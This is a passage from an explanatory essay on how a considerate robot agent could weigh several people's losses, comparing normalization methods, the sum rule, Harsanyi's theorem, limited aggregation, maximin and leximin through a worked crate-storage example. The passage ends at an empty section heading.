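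We can add a Plan 4, in which the robot shuts Ana and Ben in by stacking the crates against their doors. Their values fall to −20, while Cem and Dee are as well off as under Plan 3.

| Options | Weight for Ana and for Ben | Weight for Cem | Weight for Dee | Weighted loss, Plan 1 | Weighted loss, Plan 2 | Weighted loss, Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans 1 to 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1.40 | 2.73 | 2.60 |
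| Plans 1 to 4 | 1/30 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1.40 | 1.53 | 0.80 |

Plan 4 has a weighted loss of 2.60, the highest of the four, so the robot would never choose it. But including it changes the robot's choice from Plan 1 to Plan 3. Ana and Ben each lose 3 points because the robot had an option that was much worse for them. This failure of independence is hard to avoid in practice because the minimum is taken over every policy the agent could follow, and for a robot that can lift crates, some of those policies are very bad.

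### Variance normalization

William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defend a different scale in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020), as a way to give every person, or every moral theory, an equal say:

Vᵢ → Vᵢ / σᵢ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of person i's values across the options.

A standard deviation depends on all the options, not just the two extremes, so one terrible policy affects the weights less when there are many others. With only four options, adding Plan 4 still changes the sum rule's selection from Plan 1 to Plan 3. But if there are 1,000 options, made up of Plan 4 and equal numbers of minor variants of Plans 1, 2 and 3, Plan 4 lowers Ana's weight by 19 percent, compared with 90 percent under range normalization, and the sum rule still selects Plan 1.

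The drawback is that somebody has to decide how to count the options. If the designer lists twenty ways to arrange the crates in Cem's workshop and only one way to line the corridor, everyone's standard deviation changes, even though the robot can do nothing new.

The choice of scale matters even in simple cases, as a recent medical application shows. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare possible results of the US system for allocating donor hearts. From the answers, they learned how much weight each person gives to six outcomes, such as life years gained per donor and the distance a heart travels. The answers reveal only the ratios between a person's six weights. Before averaging, they scale each person's list of weights to a Euclidean length of 1 (the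 squares of the weights add up to 1).

Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that averaging requires a common normalization and that others are possible besides theirs, which makes the squares of each person's weights add up to 1. They could also have made the weights themselves add up to 1. The two scalings are equivalent for one person but lead to different averages across people. Someone who cares about a single outcome contributes a total weight of 1 under either scaling, but someone who cares equally about all six contributes about 2.4 when the squares add up to 1 and only 1 when the weights do.

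### The share of policies beaten

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia drop the size of values altogether and use only ranks. They score a policy π for person i by the share of all policies that she likes no better than π:

Fᵢ(π) = (volume of the policies with Vᵢ at or below Vᵢ(π)) / (volume of all policies).

There are infinitely many policies, because a policy can choose its actions at random, so they can't be counted. Each policy is instead represented by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. The possible sets of these frequencies form a solid with flat sides, whose volume a computer can estimate. Fᵢ(π) is then the probability that person i likes π at least as much as a policy drawn at random from that solid.

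The designer still has to combine the shares. One way is to add them, which is a continuous version of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for every option ranked below it. Another is to maximize the lowest share, which is called max-quantile fairness. There is provably always a policy that gives every person a share of at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, no matter how many people there are.

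In the storage example, the shares add up to 3.33 for Plan 1, 2.67 for Plan 2 and 2.33 for Plan 3. Adding Plan 4 changes these totals to 3.25, 2.75 and 2.75, so Plan 1 still wins. Adding a terrible option has little effect on ranks because it takes only one place at the bottom, however bad it is. For the same reason, ranks don't reflect the size of a disaster. If Plan 1 lowered Cem's value to −1,000 instead of 3, it would still be his last choice, the totals would be the same, and the robot would still fill his workshop. Like standard deviations, shares also depend on how the designer describes the options.

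### The warehouse experiment

To compare rules, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia simulated an inspector who looks after five warehouses, each in a normal, risky or incident state. At each step the inspector either checks one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or does nothing. An unchecked warehouse moves from normal to risky, or from risky to an incident, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Each person cares about certain warehouses and loses points whenever one of them has an incident and the inspector isn't checking it. Everyone also loses 1 point for each check.

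In the experiments, people were deliberately put on different scales by multiplying each person's incident penalties by a random number between 0.25 and the number of people. Penalties could therefore differ by a factor of up to 20 among five people and 40 among ten. One version has five people who each care about one warehouse, and the other has ten people who care about random sets of warehouses. The results are averages over ten random instances.

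The utilitarian rule added up the raw returns, and the egalitarian rule applied leximin to them. Four other rules used the share of policies that a given policy beats for each person, which the authors estimated from 500,000 random policies. Under the two approval rules, a person approves of a policy if it beats at least 80 or 90 percent of policies for her, depending on the rule, and the policy with the most approvals wins.

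The authors then range-normalized everyone's returns and calculated the Gini index and Nash welfare. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 for perfect equality. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, and higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, five people | Nash welfare, five people | Gini, ten people | Nash welfare, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin on raw returns | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
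| Sum of raw returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| 80 percent approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90 percent approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The sum almost ignored one person, and its Nash welfare in the five-person version was 0.050 because one return near zero pulls the geometric mean down. Leximin had higher Nash welfare in that version but still left large inequalities. Unlike in the storage example, a large multiplier helps a person under both rules. All returns here are losses, so the person with the largest multiplier has the most to lose and also looks worst off. The four rules based on shares differ little in Nash welfare, and in the ten-person version the differences are about the size of the standard errors. Max-quantile had the lowest inequality in both versions.

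These results are good evidence that raw learned rewards are unsafe inputs for the sum and leximin, but much weaker evidence about the two rules themselves. The authors normalized the returns before scoring the policies, but they tested the sum and leximin only on unnormalized returns. A designer who has already range-normalized everyone's values therefore can't tell from this table whether to switch to ranks.

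### Relative improvement

Range normalization reacts to terrible policies because it measures each person's gains from her worst option. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, measure them from a fixed baseline instead. In terms of welfare, person i's relative improvement is

ρᵢ = ( xᵢ − dᵢ ) / ( maxᵢ − dᵢ ), where dᵢ is her value at the baseline and maxᵢ is the best she could get.

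The rule picks the option whose lowest ρᵢ is highest. With two people, this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 for bargaining problems. It is the only solution that satisfies four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: no other option is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: names don't matter.
- Scale invariance: a positive affine transformation of one person's values changes nothing.
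- Individual monotonicity: if new options appear and the other person's best possible result stays the same, the first person doesn't end up worse off.

No rule satisfies all four axioms when there are more than two people. In that case, Han and colleagues use a leximin version, which satisfies a weaker form of monotonicity.

Their test case is statistical prediction, not reinforcement learning. They used one formula to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age. Compared with predicting the average income for everyone, using age could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers.

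Minimax regret, a common method, minimizes the largest gap between a group's prediction error and the lowest error possible for that group. It gave non-white workers 82 percent of their possible improvement and white workers −74 percent, which means white workers got worse predictions than the average would have given them. If white workers could gain 1 unit and non-white workers 10, the gaps would be 1.74 and 1.8 units. Minimax regret treats these gaps as almost equal, although 1.74 units is more than white workers could ever gain. Maximin relative improvement gave each group 57 percent of its possible improvement.

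The method aims for an equal split, so achieving one doesn't show that the method is fairer. North Dakota is also an extreme case. Han and colleagues compared pairs of groups in 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor. In 26 percent of those combinations, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's.

A side-effect penalty needs a baseline other than the starting state, because the storage plans only make people worse off. Suppose the baseline is a building that nobody can use, with a value of 0 for everyone. The lowest relative improvement is then 0.375 under Plan 1 (Cem), 0.5 under Plan 2 (Dee) and 0.7 under Plan 3 (Ana and Ben), so the robot picks Plan 3. Neither multiplying Cem's values by 10 nor adding Plan 4 changes that choice.

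But an option that is very good for one person can still change the result, even if the robot doesn't choose it. Suppose the robot could also give the other three people's rooms to Cem, which would raise his value to 20 and lower everyone else's to 1. It would not choose this plan, which gives Ana and Ben only a tenth of their best. Adding the option still lowers Cem's relative improvement under Plan 3 from 0.875 to 0.35, so the robot switches to Plan 2, where his relative improvement is 0.4. Cem gains 1 point and Dee falls from 4 to 2, only because the robot could have given Cem other people's rooms.

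## Adding up everyone's losses

Once everyone's values are on one scale, a designer can simply add the losses. If bᵢ is person i's baseline and Vᵢ(s′) is her value when the robot has finished, the sum rule (with γ = 1) lowers the robot's reward by

α₂ · Σ max( 0, bᵢ − Vᵢ(s′) ).

With α₂ = 1, the penalties for the three storage plans are 7, 8 and 9, so the robot fills Cem's workshop and he bears the whole loss.

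### Why one person ends up with the harm

The total stays the same when a point of loss moves from one person to another, so a loss of 7 for Cem counts the same as a loss of 1.75 for each of the four people. Switching to Plan 2 would reduce Cem's loss by 5 points but add 2 to each of his three neighbours' losses, raising the total by 1.

The person who loses out may be the one whose loss is hardest to prevent. In another of their gridworlds, Alamdari and colleagues had a robot fetch a package from a locked mail room and leave the only key in one of three places. Five other agents might need the key later, but most of them could not enter every room. The robot lost 1 point per step and received a bonus of α₂ times the share of the five who could still get the key. With α₂ = 1, it left the key in the nearest room, which was open to two of them. With α₂ = 5, it walked on to a room open to four.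 The fifth agent could enter only the common area, and its access was worth 1 point, less than the robot would have lost on the extra steps. With α₂ = 25, the robot left the key in the common area.

Using a sum also leads to extreme plans. Suppose the robot can split the crates between the three places, and everyone's losses are proportional to the share in each place. With half the crates in the workshop and half in the corridor, Cem loses 4.5 points and the others lose 1 each, for a total of 7.5. Putting every crate in the workshop brings the total down to 7, so the robot does that. If Cem lost 8.1 points when the workshop was full, the robot would put every crate in the corridor instead.

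*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for AI models trained on many people's preferences. In its setting, the effects a model can have form a solid with flat sides and each person's welfare is a linear function of those effects, so a weighted sum of people's welfare is generally largest at a corner. The paper also estimates the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. The model with the largest total welfare left some of these people worse off than a model that chose between responses at random.

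The sum rule's tendency towards extremes depends on losses being proportional to the share of crates in each place. If Cem's loss instead grew with the square of the share in the workshop, the robot would put about 57 percent of the crates there and the rest in the corridor, and Cem would lose about 3.1 points.

Enough very small losses can also outweigh a grave one. A loss of L is greater than the sum of n losses of size ε only when n is below L/ε. Suppose the robot could leave the crates in a public passage, where each visitor would be delayed a few seconds and lose 0.01 points. Cem would lose 7 points if the robot filled his workshop, so with more than 7/0.01 = 700 visitors, the robot fills the workshop.

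When a task repeats, it matters whether the same person would lose the least each time. Suppose there are 40 deliveries, and each causes a loss of 0.1 points if it goes to the person who minds it least that day and 0.2 if it goes to anyone else.

| | Cem always minds least | The person who minds least changes at random |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | Cem loses 4, the others nothing | Each loses about 1 |
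| Taking turns | Cem loses 1, the others 2 each | Each loses about 1.75 |

If the person who would lose least varies from case to case, everyone can expect to do better under the sum rule than by taking turns. But if that person is always Cem, he loses more so that everyone else can lose less.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published his aggregation theorem in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has three premises:

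- Each person's evaluation of gambles follows expected utility theory, so the value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability.
- The moral evaluation of gambles follows expected utility theory too.
- Ex ante Pareto: if a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

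It follows that moral value is a weighted sum of people's utilities, w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. For two people, put each person's utility on a scale from 0 (her worst outcome) to 1 (her best), and let M(a, s) be the moral value of giving Ana a and Ben s, with M(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

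- heads gives Ana a and Ben s, and tails gives both 0;
- heads gives Ana a and Ben 0, and tails gives Ana 0 and Ben s.

In both tosses, Ana has an even chance of a or 0, and Ben has an even chance of s or 0. Each is therefore indifferent between the tosses, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good. Their expected moral values must then be equal, which gives M(a, s) = M(a, 0) + M(0, s). When Ben gets 0 for certain, the moral evaluation must match Ana's, so M(a, 0) is a constant multiple of a. Likewise, M(0, s) is a constant multiple of s, so M(a, s) is a weighted sum of a and s.

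An egalitarian may object to the step that treats the two tosses as equally good, because the second always leaves somebody with nothing. But rejecting that step can lead a robot to override a preference that everyone shares. Suppose one plan takes 3 points from either Ana or Ben, depending on a coin toss, and another takes 2 points from each. Both prefer the toss, because they expect to lose only 1.5 points, but a robot that minimizes the largest loss that actually occurs picks the other plan. It could minimize the largest expected loss instead, but then it can rank a coin toss between harming Ana and harming Ben above harming either one for certain, which expected utility theory rules out. The economist Peter Diamond thought that moral evaluation should allow this ranking, because a toss gives both people a chance of escaping harm.

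The theorem suits the considerate agent in one respect, because a value function is already an expected total of rewards and the weights wᵢ correspond to caring coefficients. But it doesn't support a cap on gains. Suppose Ana is currently at 10, and an action would leave her at 15 or 9 with equal probability and affect nobody else. She prefers the action because its average is 12. With gains capped, the penalty includes only the expected loss of 0.5, so it discourages an action that is good for Ana and neutral for everyone else.

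The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, which says that it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. This principle requires that levels of well-being be comparable between people.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a more basic objection: Harsanyi's utilities represent how people rank gambles and need not measure well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. Under the theorem we still add utilities, but the sum favours equality. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with 0 have about 3.2. This is prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to somebody worse off. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) report that Sen considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics for this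 kind of reason. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, she suggests that there may be no settled fact about how large differences in well-being are, and that people's attitudes to risk are a plausible way to settle it.

The theorem applies to value functions that describe how people choose between gambles. A designer can't use it to justify adding up delays in minutes unless people are risk-neutral about their time.

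The sum rule also has two practical advantages. The sum reflects the number of people harmed, whereas the largest loss is 2 whether one person loses 2 points or 400 people lose 2 points each. The sum is also easy to compute, because adding up each person's future rewards gives the same total as adding up everyone's rewards at each future step. Alamdari and colleagues use this in their 2021 version for agents that act at the same time, where at each step the robot receives its own reward plus a weighted sum of the others' expected rewards. The largest loss can't be split into steps this way. If Ana loses 1 point in the first step and Ben loses 1 in the second, the largest loss is 1, but adding up the largest loss at each step gives 2.

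### The objection that people are separate

John Rawls and Robert Nozick objected that adding up welfare ignores the separateness of persons. Ana can sensibly accept a painful afternoon at the dentist because she is the one who avoids toothache later. But Cem gets nothing in return when his neighbours keep their corridor clear. They would save 6 points and he would lose 5, so they could compensate him in principle, but the robot has no way to arrange this.

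Utilitarians can reply that Harsanyi's theorem starts from each person's own evaluation and doesn't treat the group as one large person. Harsanyi also asked what a rational observer would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. In the storage example, a risk-neutral observer would pick Plan 1, because her expected loss is 1.75 under Plan 1, 2 under Plan 2 and 2.25 under Plan 3. Cem can object that he never actually had that equal chance, because he could not have been Ana.

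In *Aggregation within lives*, Temkin (2009) argues that adding sometimes fails even within a single life, and that the influence of Rawls and Nozick may have led many people to mistake the source of the problem. If he is right, the separateness of persons can't be the whole explanation. That does little to help a utilitarian, though, because value functions also add up rewards within a life.

### The transmitter room

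*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes a case from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has at least an hour left. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Under the sum rule, they should wait if the audience is large enough.

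Bertram doubts that Scanlon's judgment is as widely shared as the example requires. A commenter in the online discussion *Moral categories and consequentialism* says the case is not an objection to consequentialism as such, and recommends a reply by Derek Parfit. Parfit suggests that Jones matters more because he is so much worse off than the viewers. This replaces the plain sum of well-being with a weighted sum, so a large enough audience could still outweigh Jones.

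### Limited aggregation

Many people think that numbers should count in some cases but not in others. Tomlin, in *On Limited Aggregation*, contrasts two choices. In both, we can save either one person from death or a larger group from a lesser harm, which is paralysis in the first choice and a mild headache in the second. Under pure aggregation, we should save the group in both cases if it is large enough. Under anti-aggregation, we should always save the one person from death. Under limited aggregation, enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death, but no number of mild headaches can.

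*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a principle of this kind, Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim is roughly what she stands to lose if the choice goes against her, and it counts only if it is close enough in strength to the strongest competing claim.

We can apply a simple version to the storage plans, two at a time. Between Plans 1 and 2, Cem has a claim of 5 and the other three have claims of 2, which is 0.4 of his. If claims of that size count, the three win by 6 to 5. If they don't, Cem wins. The result for all three plans depends on how strong a claim has to be, relative to the strongest opposing claim, before it counts:

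| Minimum relative strength | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.4 or lower | Plan 1 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.5 | Plan 2 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.75 | No winner: Plan 2 beats Plan 1, Plan 1 beats Plan 3, and Plan 3 beats Plan 2 |
| Above 0.75 | Plan 3 |

A robot can't follow a ranking that goes in a circle. It could compare claims across all three plans at once, but then adding a plan it would never choose might change its decision.

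Philosophers have found related problems with limited aggregation. Joe Horton argues that either a losing group can overtake a winning group even though the winners have gained more and stronger claims, or merging two winning groups and two losing groups can reverse the result. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, denies that this dilemma is fatal. Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends the approach against Tomlin's charge of inconsistency.

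Utilitarians can accept that enough headaches outweigh a human life, and Schönherr notes that Alastair Norcross argues for this. A common argument goes in small steps. Enough cases of paralysis outweigh a death, enough cases of something slightly less bad outweigh those, and so on down to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than a death. Schönherr thinks that if the best objections to this argument fail, we have some reason to accept the conclusion, however unwelcome it is.

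### Fixed weights and limits on harm

A designer who wants to keep the sum but protect Cem can give him a larger caring coefficient. With a coefficient of 1.5 for Cem and 1 for the others, the penalties are 10.5, 9 and 10.5, and the robot picks Plan 2. But if the workshop belonged to Ben, the same coefficients would give penalties of 7 for filling it and 9 for Plan 2, and the robot would fill it. Giving everyone 1.5 doesn't change the ranking. Fixed weights protect a person only if the designer knows in advance who will be harmed. Equal weights are also a value judgment, as Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*.

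Wojtowicz and colleagues instead maximize the sum subject to a minimum level of welfare for each person. They prove that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Suppose the robot can split the crates and nobody may lose more than 4 points. The robot puts 40 percent of the crates in the workshop and 60 percent in the corridor. Cem loses 4, the others lose 1.2 each, and the total loss rises from 7 to 7.6. The limit has the same effect as multiplying Cem's loss by 1.2, or Ben's if the workshop were his.

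In the chatbot data, the minimum protected everyone, but average welfare fell further as the researchers raised the minimum, because protecting a few people lowered the average a lot. Some limits are also impossible to meet. Cem loses at least 2 points under every storage plan, so the robot can't keep everyone's loss to 1.

### Concave transforms

The other standard repair applies a concave function g, one that rises less and less steeply, to each person's welfare level before adding:

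Σ g(xᵢ), for example with g(x) = √x or g(x) = −1/x.

A point then counts for more when the person is badly off, and the designer doesn't have to name anyone in advance. How much protection this gives depends on the curve. Weights set by rank have a similar aim.

| Function | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 27 | 26 | 25 | Plan 1 |
| √x | 10.06 | 9.90 | 9.94 | Plan 1 |
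| −1/x | −0.78 | −0.88 | −0.68 | Plan 3 |

The square root doesn't give Cem's loss enough weight to save the workshop. The steeper function gives it more, but enough small losses can still outweigh it. If the visitors to the public passage each start at 10, it takes more than 2,331 of them to outweigh Cem's fall from 10 to 3, compared with 700 under the plain sum.

The transform also needs more information than the plain sum, because it depends on how well off each person is. If a program multiplies Cem's values by 10, the robot using −1/x switches back to Plan 1, as it does under leximin. Adding 20 points to everyone's values also makes it switch back, because the four people then seem almost equally well off and the curve gives their losses nearly equal weight. With a concave transform, the designer therefore has to decide what a welfare level of zero means.

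## Putting the worst-off person first

If the robot adds up everyone's figures, enough visitors in the public passage will outweigh Cem's workshop, however steep the curve. Maximin rules this out because it scores a plan by its lowest welfare level, min(x₁, …, xₙ).

Leximin, which breaks maximin's ties, has a similarly compact definition. If x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th lowest level under plan x, the definition that Hartman, Baghel and colleagues (2025) use in *Fairly Wired* says that x beats y if, for some k,

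x₍ₖ₎ > y₍ₖ₎, and x₍ⱼ₎ = y₍ⱼ₎ for every j < k.

No two storage plans tie for the lowest level or the largest loss, so leximin picks the same plans as maximin, Plan 3 on levels and Plan 2 on losses.

### Finding the leximin plan

With three plans, a robot can simply compare the sorted levels. If it can choose among infinitely many, a computer has to solve a series of optimization problems, which *Leximin Approximation* (2023) sets out as follows:

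1. Find the highest value that the lowest level can take, and call it z₁.
2. Among plans whose lowest level is at least z₁, find the highest value that the second-lowest level can take, and call it z₂.
3. Keep z₁ and z₂ as minimums, do the same for the third-lowest level, and so on up to the n-th.

Suppose again that the robot can split the crates between the three places and that everyone's losses are proportional to the shares. Dee can't rise above 4, and she stays there only if no crates go in the corridor. That leaves a share p for Cem's workshop and 1 − p for the shared room, which puts Cem at 7 − 4p and Ana and Ben at 7 + 3p. The first step gives z₁ = 4 and allows any p up to 3/4, the point at which Cem also falls to 4. The second step maximizes the second-lowest level, which is Cem's, so p = 0. Leximin therefore puts every crate in the shared room. Maximin stops after the first step,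 so it ranks this split equal to one that puts three quarters of the crates in the workshop and leaves Cem at 4.

The later steps are hard because the person in second-lowest place can change as the plan changes. *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) identifies the sorting inside the constraints as a main source of difficulty. *Lexicographic Minimax Load Balancing for T-Adaptive Segment Routing* (2026) faces the same problem in a computer network, where it minimizes the largest load, holds it fixed and then minimizes the second largest. One way to avoid the sorting is to work with the sum of the two lowest levels. With four people, that sum is at least T exactly when each of the six possible pairs totals at least T, which can be checked without knowing in advance who is worst off.

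Even the first step can be intractable. Hartman and colleagues study a power company that can't supply every household at once, where a household gets no use from electricity unless its full demand is met. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether every household can have power at least half the time. If the supply is half the total demand, the company would have to divide the households into two groups with exactly equal demand, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. For networks shaped like a tree, Hartman and colleagues approximate leximin by solving a series of weighted-sum problems.

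### Fixation on one person

Maximin prevents many small losses from outweighing a grave one, but only by ignoring everyone except the worst-off person. Suppose the robot could raise Dee's welfare from 4 to 4.1 by clearing a few boxes from the lift, but putting them in the only available place would lower Ana, Ben and Cem from 10 to 5 each. Total welfare would fall from 34 to 19.1. Maximin and leximin would both favour clearing the lift, even if a thousand neighbours each lost 5 points, provided nobody fell to 4 or below.

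Leximin can give the same absolute priority to the second-worst-off person. Gibson notes in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* that it ranks the levels (6, 6, 2) above (55, 5, 2). The worst-off person has 2 either way, so a gain of 1 for the second person outweighs a loss of 49 for the first.

A small loss that the robot can't avoid may decide the choice in the same way. Suppose Dee loses 0.2 points and the others lose nothing if the robot stores the crates one way, while she loses 0.1 and the others lose 5 each if it stores them another way. The lowest level is 3.8 with the first plan and 3.9 with the second, so maximin on levels picks the second. Maximin on losses avoids this mistake by picking the first, where the largest loss is 0.2 instead of 5. But if Cem has to lose either 5 or 4.9, it picks the plan with the 4.9 loss, even if that plan also makes everyone else lose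 4.8.

In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas warn of "decision paralysis" in agents with many objectives. Under strict maximin, doing nothing scores 0, and any action that does even slightly badly on one objective scores less. An action with an independent 5 percent chance of harming each of 50 people will harm at least one of them about 92 percent of the time. Paralysis is a serious problem if the agent's own task is one of the objectives in the minimum, but less so for a considerate agent, whose own reward is outside it. The largest loss is never greater than the sum of the losses, so with the same α₂, maximin on losses gives the robot less reason to stand still than the sum rule does.

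### Three kinds of leveling down

Critics often object that egalitarian rules level down, meaning that they make some people worse off without making anyone better off. This objection covers three different behaviors. For example, a robot might be able to either leave the four people at (7, 7, 7, 4) or lower the first three to Dee's level of 4. The last row of the table uses an objective from *DECAF*, (1 − β) · total − β · variance, with β = 0.9.

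| Rule | Score of (7, 7, 7, 4) | Score of (4, 4, 4, 4) | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 4 | 4 | None |
| Leximin | 4, then 7 | 4, then 4 | (7, 7, 7, 4) |
| Total minus variance | 0.98 | 1.60 | (4, 4, 4, 4) |

Maximin permits leveling down without favouring it, and leximin forbids it. A rule favours leveling down only if it penalizes inequality itself. In this example, the variance penalty favours leveling down once β exceeds about 0.84.

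*DECAF* explains that when every agent starts with nothing, agents can learn to avoid actions that would benefit them, because the first agent to gain anything makes a perfectly equal distribution less equal. It counters this by starting each agent with a small random amount. Variance alone is a bad score because a method can do well on it by failing at the task. In a task where four agents share one job, one competing method never got any agent to the job, so every agent ended with 0 and the variance of 0 was the best in the comparison.

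Maximin's indifference can also cause harm, because the robot's own reward breaks the tie. If Cem must lose 5 points whatever the robot does, maximin on losses gives the same score to a plan that spares the other three and a plan in which each of them also loses 5. The robot would then take a total of 15 points from Ana, Ben and Dee to save itself a single step.

Leximin would rank the first plan higher. But a considerate agent needs a single number to add to its own reward, and no formula can score every possible list of levels in a way that matches leximin's ranking. A designer can only approximate that ranking, for instance with very steep weights.

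### Rawls's reasons and Harsanyi's objection

The best-known defence of putting the worst-off first comes from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose for their society behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing their own position or talents. Harsanyi had used a similar device, in which each person has an equal chance of being anyone, to argue for maximising average utility. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would have no sound basis for assigning such probabilities and would want to rule out intolerable outcomes, so they would judge each arrangement by its worst position. This leads to the difference principle, which permits inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged.

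Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replies that maximin is a bad way to make decisions. Under maximin, someone in New York with a dull local job and an excellent offer in Chicago would have to refuse the offer, because taking it means flying and the plane might crash. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already called maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and gave reasons for the first that don't depend on the second.

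One such reason is reciprocity, the idea that everyone should benefit from an arrangement. Judging whether they do requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for a side-effect penalty. In his later book *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls measures benefit relative to an equal division of income and wealth, according to *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025). Measuring it relative to an unjust status quo would carry over the bargaining power that past injustice had created.

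Harsanyi also attacks the standard of fairness directly. In his example, two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient because he is less fortunate. This depends on how one measures welfare. If it means remaining months of life, the options might be (480, 0) for treating the healthier patient and (0, 3) for treating the cancer patient, with the healthier patient's months listed first. The two options tie under maximin, and leximin favors treating the healthier patient. Harsanyi's conclusion follows only if the cancer patient counts as worse off even when the other patient dies, for example because his life as a whole has gone worse.

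Another of Harsanyi's cases doesn't have this gap. An extremely expensive treatment could very slightly help one person with a severe intellectual disability, but only if society denied higher education to some of its most gifted members. The difference principle requires the treatment however many students lose out. Rawls accepts implications of this kind because he thinks favouring whoever benefits more would treat the other person merely as a means. Harsanyi answers that denying someone a resource he had no prior right to isn't using him, and that if it were, the students could make the same complaint.

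Rawls's answer to the small cases was that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle". He meant it for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economic system, not for how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense", since a health service faces the pneumonia problem with hundreds of thousands of patients. Harsanyi is right that the number of people can't be what matters. Rawls can still say that basic institutions are special because they shape people's whole lives and nobody can easily opt out of them. But that reply doesn't help a designer who wants to use maximin for a storage robot, which is much more like the doctor than a constitution.

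Harsanyi does accept maximin as a practical approximation in work on income tax, because it requires fewer detailed comparisons of utility between people. A designer with poorly calibrated value functions might find it useful for the same reason, if she can at least tell who is worst off.

### The equity axiom

In the 1970s, Amartya Sen compared the two rules by the information they use. Maximin uses only people's levels, while the sum uses only their gains and losses. In choosing between Plans 1 and 3, the sum compares Cem's 4 points with the 6 that Ana and Ben would save, and it gives the same result whether Dee's level is 4 or −100.

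The sum rule violates Sen's weak equity axiom, which says that if one person gets less well-being than another from any given amount of a resource, she should receive more of it. Suppose the robot has 10 hours to spend helping Ana and Dee, and h hours give Ana √h points of well-being but Dee only half as many. The sum rule gives Ana 8 hours and Dee 2, because Ana gets more from the same amount of time. Maximin gives Dee 8 hours and Ana 2, which leaves each with about 1.4 points.

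Leximin is based on a stronger axiom, named after the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose two plans differ for only two people, and moving from the first plan to the second helps the worse-off of the two and hurts the better-off without reversing their order. Under this axiom, the second plan is at least as good. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies Hammond's axiom together with anonymity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and the strong Pareto principle, under which a plan that helps someone and hurts nobody is better. The sum rule violates Hammond's axiom, and maximin violates strong Pareto, as the tie between (7, 7, 7, 4) and (4, 4, 4, 4) shows.

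The axiom concerns only two people at a time, but it puts no limit on how much one may lose for the other's gain. Under it, lowering Ana from 10 to 5 is justified if that raises Dee from 4 to 4.1. Doing the same to Ben to raise Dee to 4.2, and then to Cem to raise her to 4.3, is also justified. Together, three people have lost 15 points so that one could gain 0.3. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to reject the first step or one of the other axioms. Under a milder principle, a change is justified only if the worse-off person gains as much as the better-off person loses, and many rules besides leximin satisfy this principle.

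### How much total welfare maximin gives up

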